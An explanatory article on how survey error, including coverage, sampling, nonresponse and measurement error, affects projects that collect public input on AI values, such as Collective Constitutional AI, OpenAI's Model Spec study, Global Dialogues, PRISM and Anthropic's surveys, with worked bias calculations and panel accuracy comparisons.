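# Survey errors in the collection of human values for AI systems

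## How a survey works and where error enters

Value elicitation means asking people how an AI system should behave or what it should value. Developers and researchers do this with questionnaires, online votes on short statements, and comparisons in which people pick the better of two chatbot answers. Some use the results to write a constitution, a list of principles that a developer trains a language model to follow. A language model is the kind of program behind a chatbot, which learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Others collect people's rankings or ratings of model responses, called preference data, and use them to train or test models.

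Collecting human values for AI systems involves asking some people in order to learn about more people, as surveys do. The textbook *Survey Methodology* (Groves, Fowler and colleagues, 2009) defines a survey as a systematic way of gathering information from members of a population, often a sample, to describe the population in numbers. In survey research, "error" means any difference between the survey's figure and the true value for the population, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have developed a framework called total survey error, which they use to trace the gap between an estimate and the truth to each stage of the survey.

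### From a click to a percentage

Suppose a developer surveys a country's adults to learn what share of them think a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice. The developer has to make two inferences, which Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* separates using a similar example about online privacy in France. The first, which survey researchers call measurement, is from a person's answer to that person's attitude. The second, called representation, is from the attitudes of the people who answered to those of the whole population. A survey needs both good questions and a good sample, because improving one does not correct errors in the other.

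Representation begins with the target population, the people a study is meant to describe, which here is all adults in the country. Researchers then need a sampling frame, the list or channel from which they can draw participants, such as a population register or the membership of a paid survey website. If the frame leaves out part of the population, and that part thinks differently about chatbots, the estimate suffers from coverage error. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the framework to social media data, stresses that this error exists before anyone draws a sample. Drawing the sample adds sampling error, because another draw would have selected different people and produced a slightly different estimate. Some of the people in the sample then decline to take part, and if their willingness to answer is related to their opinion, the result is nonresponse bias. Researchers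 often try to correct for these problems by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Weighting can also introduce error, which survey researchers list separately as adjustment error.

Measurement begins with a concept, in this case people's views on medical advice from chatbots. The researcher turns the concept into a question, which may fail to capture it. For example, nearly everyone would answer yes to "Should AI be careful with health topics?", which would reveal little about their views on refusals. Respondents may also answer a good question inaccurately because they cannot recall the information they need or do not want to admit what they think. Finally, researchers edit the data by removing duplicates, sorting free-text comments into categories, and discarding entries that look careless. This step is fairly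 mechanical in an ordinary poll, but condensing thousands of written comments into a short list of principles involves far more editing and far more judgment.

### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

An error at any of these stages can be systematic or random. To tell the two apart, Bit by Bit has the reader imagine 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. The estimates would scatter, and their variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. (The square root of the variance is the standard error, the figure behind the "margin of error" in news reports.) The bias is the distance between that average and the truth. Survey researchers combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

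mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula comes from writing each survey's error as the difference between its estimate and the average estimate, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the repetitions leaves the variance plus the squared bias. The cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose the true share in favor of refusal in the chatbot survey is 50%, and a flaw in the frame or wording pushes the estimates up by 5 points on average. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The typical error, in points, is the square root of the mean squared error.

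| Respondents | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 100,000 | 5 points | 0.16 points | 5.0 points |

Increasing the number of respondents from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the total error by only about a quarter of a point. An unbiased random sample of only 100 people, with a standard error of 5 points, would be as accurate as the biased survey of 100,000. The larger biased survey is also more misleading than the smaller one, because its 95% confidence interval would almost never include the true value of 50%, while roughly one in nine surveys of 1,000 would publish an interval that does.

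In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) apply the total survey error framework to training on human preferences. They observe that, of all the errors they list, only random sampling error vanishes as the sample grows. Collecting more answers, which AI projects can often do cheaply, therefore does not eliminate the other errors. They also argue that developers should train models on axioms set in advance instead of on observed human behavior. The statistical point does not depend on that conclusion, and a developer who asks the public to supply the axioms would still face survey errors.

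Random error can also persist in a large sample if it enters at a stage that the extra data do not affect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which one language model grades the output of another. The scores depend on which model does the grading and how its instructions are phrased, and adding test items does not reduce the error from either source. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, conventional 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

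The published margin of error covers only part of a survey's error. According to *Linking Administrative Data* (2017), the media and the public fixate on this margin (the familiar "19 times out of 20"), while survey methodologists regard questionnaire design, data collection and the adjustment for nonresponse as the major sources of error in many surveys. The aim is to reduce total error, which can mean accepting some bias. A method with a bias of 1 point and a standard error of 1 point has a typical error of 1.4 points, so it is more accurate than an unbiased method with a standard error of 3 points.

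### How a person arrives at an answer

Much of the bias on the measurement side comes from how respondents arrive at their answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe answering an attitude question as a four-stage process. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper that introduces survey methods to AI researchers, call the stages comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping.

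Take the statement "A chatbot should refuse to give medical advice", with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

- **Comprehension.** The respondent works out what the statement is about. One person pictures a cancer diagnosis and another the dose on a packet of painkillers.
- **Retrieval.** The respondent searches memory for relevant beliefs, experiences and feelings. Tourangeau and Rasinski liken this to sampling: nobody recalls everything, and whatever comes to mind most easily gets more than its share. A news story from last week may crowd out a conviction of many years.
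- **Integration.** The respondent weighs what came to mind and combines it into a judgment.
- **Mapping.** The respondent fits the judgment to one of the options on offer, and may edit it on the way to stay consistent with earlier answers or to make a better impression.

An attitude can therefore be stable while the answers vary, because respondents put their answers together on the spot. Tourangeau and Rasinski report an experiment that shows how much comprehension alone can affect answers. They asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favored the bill and 62.5% said they did not know. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% favored it and 55% said they did not know. Respondents had apparently taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure. When the experiment was repeated with another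 unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared if the wording made clear what the issue was.

The four stages take effort, and respondents often satisfice, which means they give an answer that is good enough to move on without thinking it through. They may take the first acceptable option, or click the same column all the way down a grid. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people did not read every option in a select-all-that-apply list, and other work in which shortcuts became more common as questionnaires grew longer. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) treats satisficing as a supplement to the four-stage model that adds motivation, which the model had neglected. Motivation deserves attention in AI work, where the respondent may be a paid worker on the several-hundredth item of the day. The evidence there is suggestive at best. Eckman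 and colleagues mention a study in which people flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later in the task, but its design could not separate fatigue from other causes.

### What developers do with the answers

A constitution shapes a model through text that models produce. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the original method, Constitutional AI. The developer starts with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, and gives it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The model replies, criticizes its reply by the constitution's principles, and writes a revised version. The developer then trains a model on the revisions. The instruction for the critique can be very short. The one in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) inserts a single principle and asks for the problems with the answer relative to it. Next, the newly trained model writes pairs of responses, and a feedback model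 chooses the better of each pair according to a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The feedback model thus uses the principles to grade cases that the people who wrote them never saw. Its choices drive reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly scored responses more likely.

Preference data come from people's judgments of individual cases. A labeler, typically a paid worker, reads a prompt with two or more responses and ranks them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response by how people would probably rank it. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Since the reward model also scores responses that no labeler has read, a quirk that most labelers share will affect the scores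 of many responses they never judged. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts the tens of thousands of preference labels behind RLHF with Constitutional AI, which needs people mostly to decide on the principles. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists some newer methods in which models judge responses by rubrics that people or other models write.

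The way constitutions are used in training has changed since the original method. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses its constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses. A constitution also doesn't have to come from a survey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's own intentions for Claude, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the principles behind the Swiss model Apertus derive from Swiss constitutional values. Survey error affects a constitution only to the extent that people's answers went into it.

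### How asking for values differs from a poll

A labeling task looks much like a web survey, with a prompt, a few options, and a button for the next screen, but Eckman and colleagues describe several differences. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, and stop when the questions run out, whereas labelers judge many similar items, usually about something other than themselves, and often continue until they choose to quit. Pollsters want to estimate a proportion in the population, while developers want a model to learn patterns from the labels and predict labels for new items. The labels on any single item therefore need not match the public's split on that item, though the public's views should be present across all the items.

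Both kinds of work still need accurate answers from a suitable mix of people. To show why the mix matters, Eckman and colleagues describe a keen cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes. The cyclist may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to judge that they show one. A model trained on labels from many such people will flag too many violations, so the mix matters even when nobody is trying to estimate a percentage.

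Eckman and colleagues can cite an experiment to support the need for accuracy. Researchers randomly assigned labelers to mark hate speech and offensive language in tweets on either one screen or two separate screens. Survey research predicts that people consider each option more carefully when it stands alone, and the labelers with separate screens did mark more tweets in both categories. Models trained on their labels also performed better on several measures. Few of the parallels between surveys and labeling have such evidence behind them. Eckman and colleagues proposed most of them as hypotheses, and knew of no research on whether plainer wording in labeling instructions improves the labels.

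Errors are harder to measure in value elicitation than in election polls, because no election result or census records what people want from a chatbot. Hansen, Benson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Survey Quality* that survey organizations seldom calculate the mean squared error even for ordinary statistics, partly because they often do not know the true values and must borrow a benchmark, such as a census, that may itself be inaccurate. A researcher studying values can show that two wordings or two samples give different results, and so that at least one of them is off, but cannot tell which. Some would question whether "error" is the right word in such cases. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, proposes that researchers either reserve the term for differences between true and measured values or rename the whole framework "total survey measurement variation".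 The framework remains useful when the true value is unknown. According to the abstract of the review article *Total survey error*, its lasting value is at the design stage, where researchers balance costs against the various errors.

A poll yields a percentage, which readers can discount if they learn of a flaw, but a survey used to write a constitution determines whether each statement becomes a rule. If a project adopts every statement that more than half of its participants support, a bias that overstates support by 5 points makes no difference to a statement with 80% support, but it turns one with 48% into a principle. The harm from a bias therefore depends on how close support is to the cutoff as well as on the size of the bias. Preference data has no such cutoff to inspect. Rodemann and colleagues warn that training before deployment encodes such biases in the model, where developers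 can hardly separate them from everything else it has learned.

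## How AI projects collect people's values

Since 2023, AI companies and nonprofits have run several large projects to learn what people want from AI systems. Researchers also reuse data from general surveys that had little to do with AI, mostly to test whether a model's answers resemble people's.

Many of the participants come from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take online studies, usually for pay. PureSpectrum, Prolific and YouGov, which appear below, supply such participants. A research team usually tells the company what mix of people it wants, for example by setting a quota (a target number) for each age group, and the company finds members who fit. In a probability sample, by contrast, invitations go to people selected at random, and every member of the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

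### Voting on statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on AI, had 1,002 US adults draft a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers recruited participants through PureSpectrum to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, and screened them with two multiple-choice questions. In one, people picked the topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, from a list that included the economy, TikTok and the 2024 elections. In the other, they picked the subjects of news articles they had read in the past four months. Only people who chose "Generative AI/Chat GPT" both times could take part. The researchers added this screen because pilots without it had brought in more spam.

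Participants then used a web app built around Polis, an online platform on which people vote on each other's statements. The researchers explained that the results would become rules for training an AI chatbot, and asked participants to contribute principles for its behavior. Participants clicked "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" for each statement. Polis normally lets people add statements at any time, but Huang and colleagues required participants to vote on at least 30 statements first, or on all of them if fewer were available. This reduced duplicate and nonsensical entries.

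The researchers supplied 21 seed statements so that the first participants had something to vote on. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. Seven of the seeds drew on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. The researchers wrote the rest to cover a range of views and phrasings, from "The AI should be obedient to the user" to "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". One seed favored the common good over individual rights, and another favored individual liberty over collective welfare. Participants did not see examples of how a model would act on a principle, and they could vote on each other's statements but not discuss them.

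The participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive entries, and statements too badly phrased to understand. They also removed statements that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as the statement that the AI should report illegal activity. Where possible, they reworded entries instead of deleting them. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. This left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, which would be about 140 per statement if spread evenly across those 275.

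Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a project to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support across opinion groups into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it.

OpenAI funded a trial of a related method, Democratic Fine-Tuning, with 500 people sampled to represent the US population. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the trial focused on divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to a user who asks for advice about abortion. The organizers compiled the moral intuitions judged wisest into what they called a "moral graph", which developers could use in training.

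The Collective Intelligence Project has since set up a recurring international exercise, Global Dialogues. It recruits participants through Prolific and hosts the discussion on Remesh, a platform for large online conversations. A session takes 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*.

On Remesh, everyone responds to the same prompts, whereas participants in the constitution project could propose any principle they liked. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a report on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes how participants write a short statement in reply to a prompt. They then vote on whether they agree with other participants' statements, and choose one statement from each pair they are shown. A typical dialogue includes about ten prompts. The United Nations has run more than 60 of these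 dialogues, some in support of peace negotiations.

In the eighth round of Global Dialogues, conducted for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the organizers and Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how societies should share the wealth that AI creates. Participants read about two futures in which AI handles most tasks. One guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, and the other guaranteed everyone an income. Participants chose one and explained why, and others voted on the explanations. One supporter of guaranteed income wrote, "People can do meaningful things without having to work just to survive", and 62% agreed.

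Each of the earlier rounds was about the same size. The first seven had between 971 and 1,280 participants each, from roughly 55 to 65 countries, and produced about 7,500 responses in total, according to Hadfield and Konya (2026) in *The Global Representativeness Index*. They describe the recruitment as online purposive sampling, in which organizers select people to suit the study's aims instead of drawing them at random. The data contain yes-or-no votes, choices between pairs and open-ended answers, according to *CIP Research Fellowship*, the Collective Intelligence Project's call for researchers to analyze them. The call also suggests studying the written feedback across languages and cultures.

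The topics change from round to round, but the organizers repeat a core set of questions to track change over time. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that in 2025 they ran a round every other month and asked about trust in chatbots, emotional support from AI, AI companions, children's use of AI, and work.

Global Dialogues has several intended uses, unlike a project that collects values only to write a constitution. Its organizers want the results to inform decisions about AI development and policy, and to serve as raw material for tests of AI models. Companies, governments and civil society groups can submit questions. Most of the data are open to anyone, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* reports that more than 500 people from 30 countries entered a contest to build something with them. Entries included research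 papers, games, poems and new benchmarks. The organizers describe the eighth round as a structured global dialogue, not a nationally representative poll, and did not aim for statistical precision within any one country.

### Judging model responses

OpenAI collected preference data to get public input on its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

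OpenAI generated prompts for the study and selected ones on which people could reasonably disagree about the best response. The researchers based the prompts on sections of the Model Spec that involve value judgments, such as those on fairness, empathy, political opinions and erotic content, but OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec itself. Each participant worked through between 5 and 20 prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which later published data from the same participants, gives some examples. In one prompt, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership wants to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

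Participants saw four possible responses to each prompt, ranked them from best to worst, and explained their ranking in writing. OpenAI says it generated three of the responses to reflect different realistic opinions about the best answer and added one from its model GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues describe the set slightly differently, as a random draw from responses that a model wrote to simulate various viewpoints.

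They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive number meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative number meant it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. For example, one criterion for the basic income prompt was that the model take a clear, one-sided stance. A participant who strongly preferred a balanced answer could rate it −9, and one who only slightly preferred balance could rate it −2. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so only the person who wrote each one rated it.

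OpenAI used the rankings to look for places where the public's preferences differed from the Model Spec. It had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec, compared the two sets of rankings, and considered changing the Spec where they differed. The company adopted some changes after an internal review and put off or rejected others.

Hitzig and colleagues used the ratings to build a public dataset, CoVal, which is meant to show why people prefer one response to another. They used language models to filter out entries that ignored the instructions (such as "+1" or "I like this"), contradicted themselves or had little to do with the prompt. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. One version of the dataset keeps all the criteria, including those that conflict. For a shorter version, the researchers selected up to four criteria per prompt that participants rated highly and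 that a single response could satisfy together.

To check whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers ran a follow-up study on 140 of the prompts. 685 of the original participants returned, and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt: the original favorite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

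Participants in OpenAI's study judged responses to prompts that the company had chosen, whereas those in PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, wrote their own prompts. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, mainly through Prolific, and had them chat in English with 21 language models. Some conversations were about values or controversial issues, while others were "unguided" and could be on any topic participants chose. One participant began by asking whether the model thought Jesus was real.

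PRISM participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. At the start of each conversation, they saw responses from several models and scored each one. Afterward they used seven sliders to rate qualities of the response they had preferred, including fluency and fit with their own values. Researchers can therefore compare what people said they wanted in general with the responses they chose. The dataset is available for training and testing models, and Kirk and colleagues did not produce it for any one developer's rules.

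### Questionnaires and interviews

Anthropic has also asked people about AI in a survey much closer to an ordinary opinion poll. The first wave of its survey series, Anthropic Public Record, included 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov conducted the survey with members of its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025.

The survey used 52 separate samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The target was about 1,000 people in most of them and about 500 in Puerto Rico and five of the less populous states. The number of people surveyed ranged from 232 in Alaska to 1,902 in New York. YouGov set quotas within each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Because the targets were similar for states with very different populations, residents of less populous states made up too large a share of the national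 sample. Anthropic therefore weighted the results to match each state's share of the population and the shares of the groups covered by the quotas.

The questions took several forms:

- Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17.
- From a list of 20 possible harms, they marked those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale.
- For 14 tasks at work, they judged how well AI could do the task today and said how much AI involvement they would want in their own job.
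- They also said how involved the government should be in eight areas, including privacy, child safety and national security.

Respondents could choose only three hopes but any number of harms, so Anthropic cautions against comparing the percentages from those two questions. It describes the first wave as a baseline and plans to repeat the survey regularly to track how attitudes change. The questions concern AI in society and at work, and respondents did not vote on rules for Claude.

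Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, its chatbot website, to talk to a version of Claude prompted to act as an interviewer. In all, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-up questions to their replies. The list included "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and a question about whether AI had ever taken a step toward that vision. The follow-up questions could change the focus of an interview. Many people began by talking about getting more work done, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped this would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families or for other parts of life.

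Because there were so many interviews, Anthropic had Claude sort the answers into categories. Claude assigned each person's main wish to a single category, such as "professional excellence" or "time freedom". A person's concerns could fall into several categories, because people tended to mention more than one concern. Claude also picked out representative quotations, and staff reviewed the published ones to remove identifying details. Anthropic presents the study as an attempt to learn what a good future with AI would look like to people who already use it.

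### Surveys that AI researchers reuse

Social scientists have run the World Values Survey since the early 1980s, before any of these projects began, to ask people in many countries about religion, family, politics, trust and moral questions. Interviewers mostly speak to respondents face to face, in the languages of each country, and record their answers as choices from a list or positions on a scale. Hadfield and Konya count 403,000 respondents over seven waves, with 9,000 to 85,000 per wave, and classify it as a large probability survey. The survey is designed to study how values differ between societies and change over time, so most of its questions do not mention AI.

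AI researchers use existing surveys to compare a model's answers with people's. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA with 2,556 multiple-choice questions taken from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They put the questions to a language model and measured how closely its answers matched those that respondents in each country had already given.

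Huang and colleagues used a similar benchmark, OpinionQA, to compare models with Americans of different political views. Its questions come from US opinion surveys. Both benchmarks compare a trained model with people's answers, whereas the votes in the constitution project determined what went into the training.

### The projects compared

In the table below, the frame includes any condition for taking part.

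| Project | Population and number | Frame | Language | Answer format | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults; 1,002 | PureSpectrum, with a screen for familiarity with generative AI | English | Agree, disagree or pass on statements; own statements | Constitution for an experimental model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study and CoVal | People in 19 countries; about 1,000 | Opt-in participants able to read English | English for reading; native language allowed for explanations | Rankings of four responses; criteria rated from −10 to 10 | Changes to the Model Spec; public dataset |
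| Global Dialogues | People worldwide; about 1,000 per round | Prolific | Several | Votes, choices between pairs, open-ended answers | Open data for developers, policymakers and researchers |
| PRISM | People from 75 countries; 1,500 | Mainly Prolific | English | Scores for responses in live chats; background survey | Preference data for research |
| Anthropic's interviews | Claude users; 80,508 | Everyone with a Claude.ai account | 70 languages | Open-ended interview with an AI interviewer | Research on users' hopes and concerns |
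| Anthropic Public Record | US residents aged 16 and over; 51,993 | YouGov's online panel | English in the published questions | Choices from lists; rating scales | Tracking public attitudes |
| World Values Survey | Residents of participating countries; 403,000 over seven waves | National samples, mostly for face-to-face interviews | Languages of each country | Choices from lists; rating scales | Social research; later reused to test models |
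| GlobalOpinionQA | Respondents to existing international surveys | The samples of those surveys | English versions of the questions | Multiple choice | Comparing models' answers with those of national publics |

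## Sampling frames: who can be selected

Every project described so far recruited through some list or channel, and people outside it had no chance of taking part. This causes coverage error if the people outside hold different views from those inside. The size of the error follows from how averages combine. If *m* is the share of the target population that the frame leaves out, the population's mean is (1 − *m*) × (mean of those covered) + *m* × (mean of those left out). Even a perfect survey of everyone in the frame would find only the mean of those covered. Subtracting the population's mean from it gives

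bias = share left out × (mean of those covered − mean of those left out)

Coverage bias equals the share of the population left out of the frame multiplied by the gap in opinion between the people inside and outside it, so the bias is small if either factor is small. A frame that misses half the population causes no bias on a question where both halves agree, and one that misses 2% can shift a percentage by at most 2 points, even if everyone outside it disagrees with everyone inside. The bias varies between questions in the same survey because the gap in opinion changes while the share left out stays the same.

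### The familiarity screen

The Collective Constitutional AI project narrowed its frame by requiring people to have recently discussed and read about generative AI. Huang and colleagues added this screen after attempts to teach participants about the topic had failed to fix the poor data in their pilots. They cited a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, and therefore assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much.

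Suppose the screen left out exactly the other 42%, and 70% of the people who passed it supported a given principle, compared with 55% of those who failed. Support among all adults would be 0.58 × 70 + 0.42 × 55 = 63.7%, but the project would find 70%. The bias is 0.42 × 15 = 6.3 percentage points, about four times the standard error of a random sample of 1,000 people.

The 15-point gap is an assumption, because Huang and colleagues did not report how people who failed the screen would have voted. The real gap is unknown for every principle in the constitution, but answers to other questions about AI suggest that it could be much smaller or somewhat larger. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), compared people by how much they had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, 29% expected AI to affect them positively over the next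 20 years, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little and 8% of those who had heard nothing. But the first two groups differed by only 2 points (39% and 41%) when asked whether AI would harm society. Only 127 people had heard nothing, and half of them were unsure about AI's effect on society.

The share left out was probably larger than 42%, because a person can have heard of ChatGPT without discussing it or reading about it. According to PRSA's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023), 18% of US adults had heard a lot about ChatGPT and 39% had heard a little. If the screen had admitted only those who had heard a lot, the same 15-point gap would have produced a bias of 12.3 points.

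The people left out also differed from the rest. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that people with higher incomes and more formal education were particularly likely to know about ChatGPT. A screen based on awareness would exclude far fewer people now. Gottfried and colleagues found that 87% of US adults had heard at least a little about chatbots by February 2026. Such a screen would still exclude older people more often, since 30% of those aged 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 5% of those under 30.

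### Who is missing from other frames

Companies recruit members of opt-in panels through ads on social media and search engines, websites that reward people for taking surveys, and direct sign-up. Some suppliers are marketplaces that draw on many panels at once. Researchers therefore seldom know exactly who could have ended up in the sample. Murray-Watters, Zins and Sakshaug (2025) point out in *Nonprobability samples and uncertainty* that there is no general method for constructing unbiased estimates without a known frame.

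Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three opt-in samples of US adults from 2021 with government statistics. On average, the samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 percentage points. They overstated the share receiving food stamps by 16 points and the share in one-car households by 15. False answers account for some of these differences, so the figures do not measure coverage alone.

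A language requirement narrows the frame further. OpenAI's study of its Model Spec included residents of Mexico and Japan, but only those who could read English, and most adults in those countries cannot read it well enough to compare long chatbot responses. Those who can are likely to be more educated and more exposed to foreign media than their compatriots. Even careful national surveys have such gaps. Gottfried and colleagues interviewed people in English and Spanish, and note that their figures for Asian Americans represent English speakers only. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to affect them positively than negatively (41% against 20%), but the survey did not measure whether those who speak little English agree.

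All the online projects leave out people without internet access. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion remain offline. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives ITU's figures for who uses the internet: 93% of people in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 82% in towns and cities and 63% in rural areas, and 79% of men and 74% of women. An online project therefore cannot select about two-thirds of the people in a low-income country.

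A company has a complete list of its own customers, but that list may cover very little of the public. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to its interviews. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 6% of US adults use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini. Even the combined customer lists of every company would leave out the half of US adults who do not use chatbots, including many of the people who object most to them. Gottfried and colleagues found that majorities of non-users cited privacy concerns and possible inaccuracies, both of which bear on how a chatbot should behave, although lack of interest was the most common major reason.

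The table below assumes the same 15-point gap for several frames, to show how much the error depends on the share of people each frame leaves out. The real gap would vary with the frame and the question.

| Frame | Target population | Share left out | Bias with a 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who had heard of ChatGPT, March 2023 | US adults | 42% | 6.3 points |
| Americans who had heard of chatbots, February 2026 | US adults | 13% | 2.0 points |
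| US chatbot users, 2026 | US adults | 51% | 7.7 points |
| US Claude users, 2026 | US adults | 94% | 14.1 points |
| Internet users, 2026 | World population | 24% | 3.6 points |
| Internet users in low-income countries, 2026 | People in those countries | 68% | 10.2 points |

### Why a matched sample is not a probability sample

Most of the AI projects set quotas or otherwise matched their participants to the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. The resulting sample has the right proportion of older women or of people from the South, but everyone in it joined a survey panel. Matching makes the sample accurate on other questions only if panel members in each group think like the rest of that group.

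A survey can fill its quota for older people exactly and still misstate their views. About 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots. Suppose that 60% of the older members of an online panel do, because they spend more time online, and that 70% of older users but only 40% of older non-users support some principle. Support in the whole age group would be 0.23 × 70 + 0.77 × 40 = 46.9%, while support among the panel's older members would be 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 40 = 58%. The survey would overstate older people's support by about 11 points.

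A probability sample is drawn at random, so the researcher does not have to assume that panel members resemble their group. The sample tends to match the frame on every characteristic, including those that nobody thought to measure. Because the chances of selection are known, the researcher can also calculate a margin of error. For a quota sample, a margin of error depends on the assumption that selection within the quotas was as good as random.

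Panel companies' records also limit which characteristics researchers can match on. Huang and colleagues could not match their sample on race because they relied on the demographic information PureSpectrum tracked. They call their participants a representative sample of US adults, but they also say they want to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the whole US public.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples. The papers used the word "representative" inconsistently, and the reviewers argue that this created an "illusion of representation". Readers who see the word in an AI paper should check whether it refers to random selection, quotas or weighting.

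### How accurate the panels are

Researchers can test a panel by asking its members about facts for which good government statistics exist. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each in the summer of 2021. Three came from probability panels, which had recruited members by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses. The other three came from opt-in suppliers, which filled quotas on age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. The researchers weighted all six in the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks on topics such as work, health, family and voting.

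| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

Even the worst probability panel, with an average error of 3.0 points, was more accurate than the best opt-in sample, which had an average error of 5.0. Opt-in samples were least accurate for young and Hispanic adults, which is a concern for projects that report results by group. The figures for these two subgroups are based on the 25 benchmarks available for them. The researchers attribute much of the opt-in error to people who answered carelessly or falsely, so a better sampling frame would not remove all of it.

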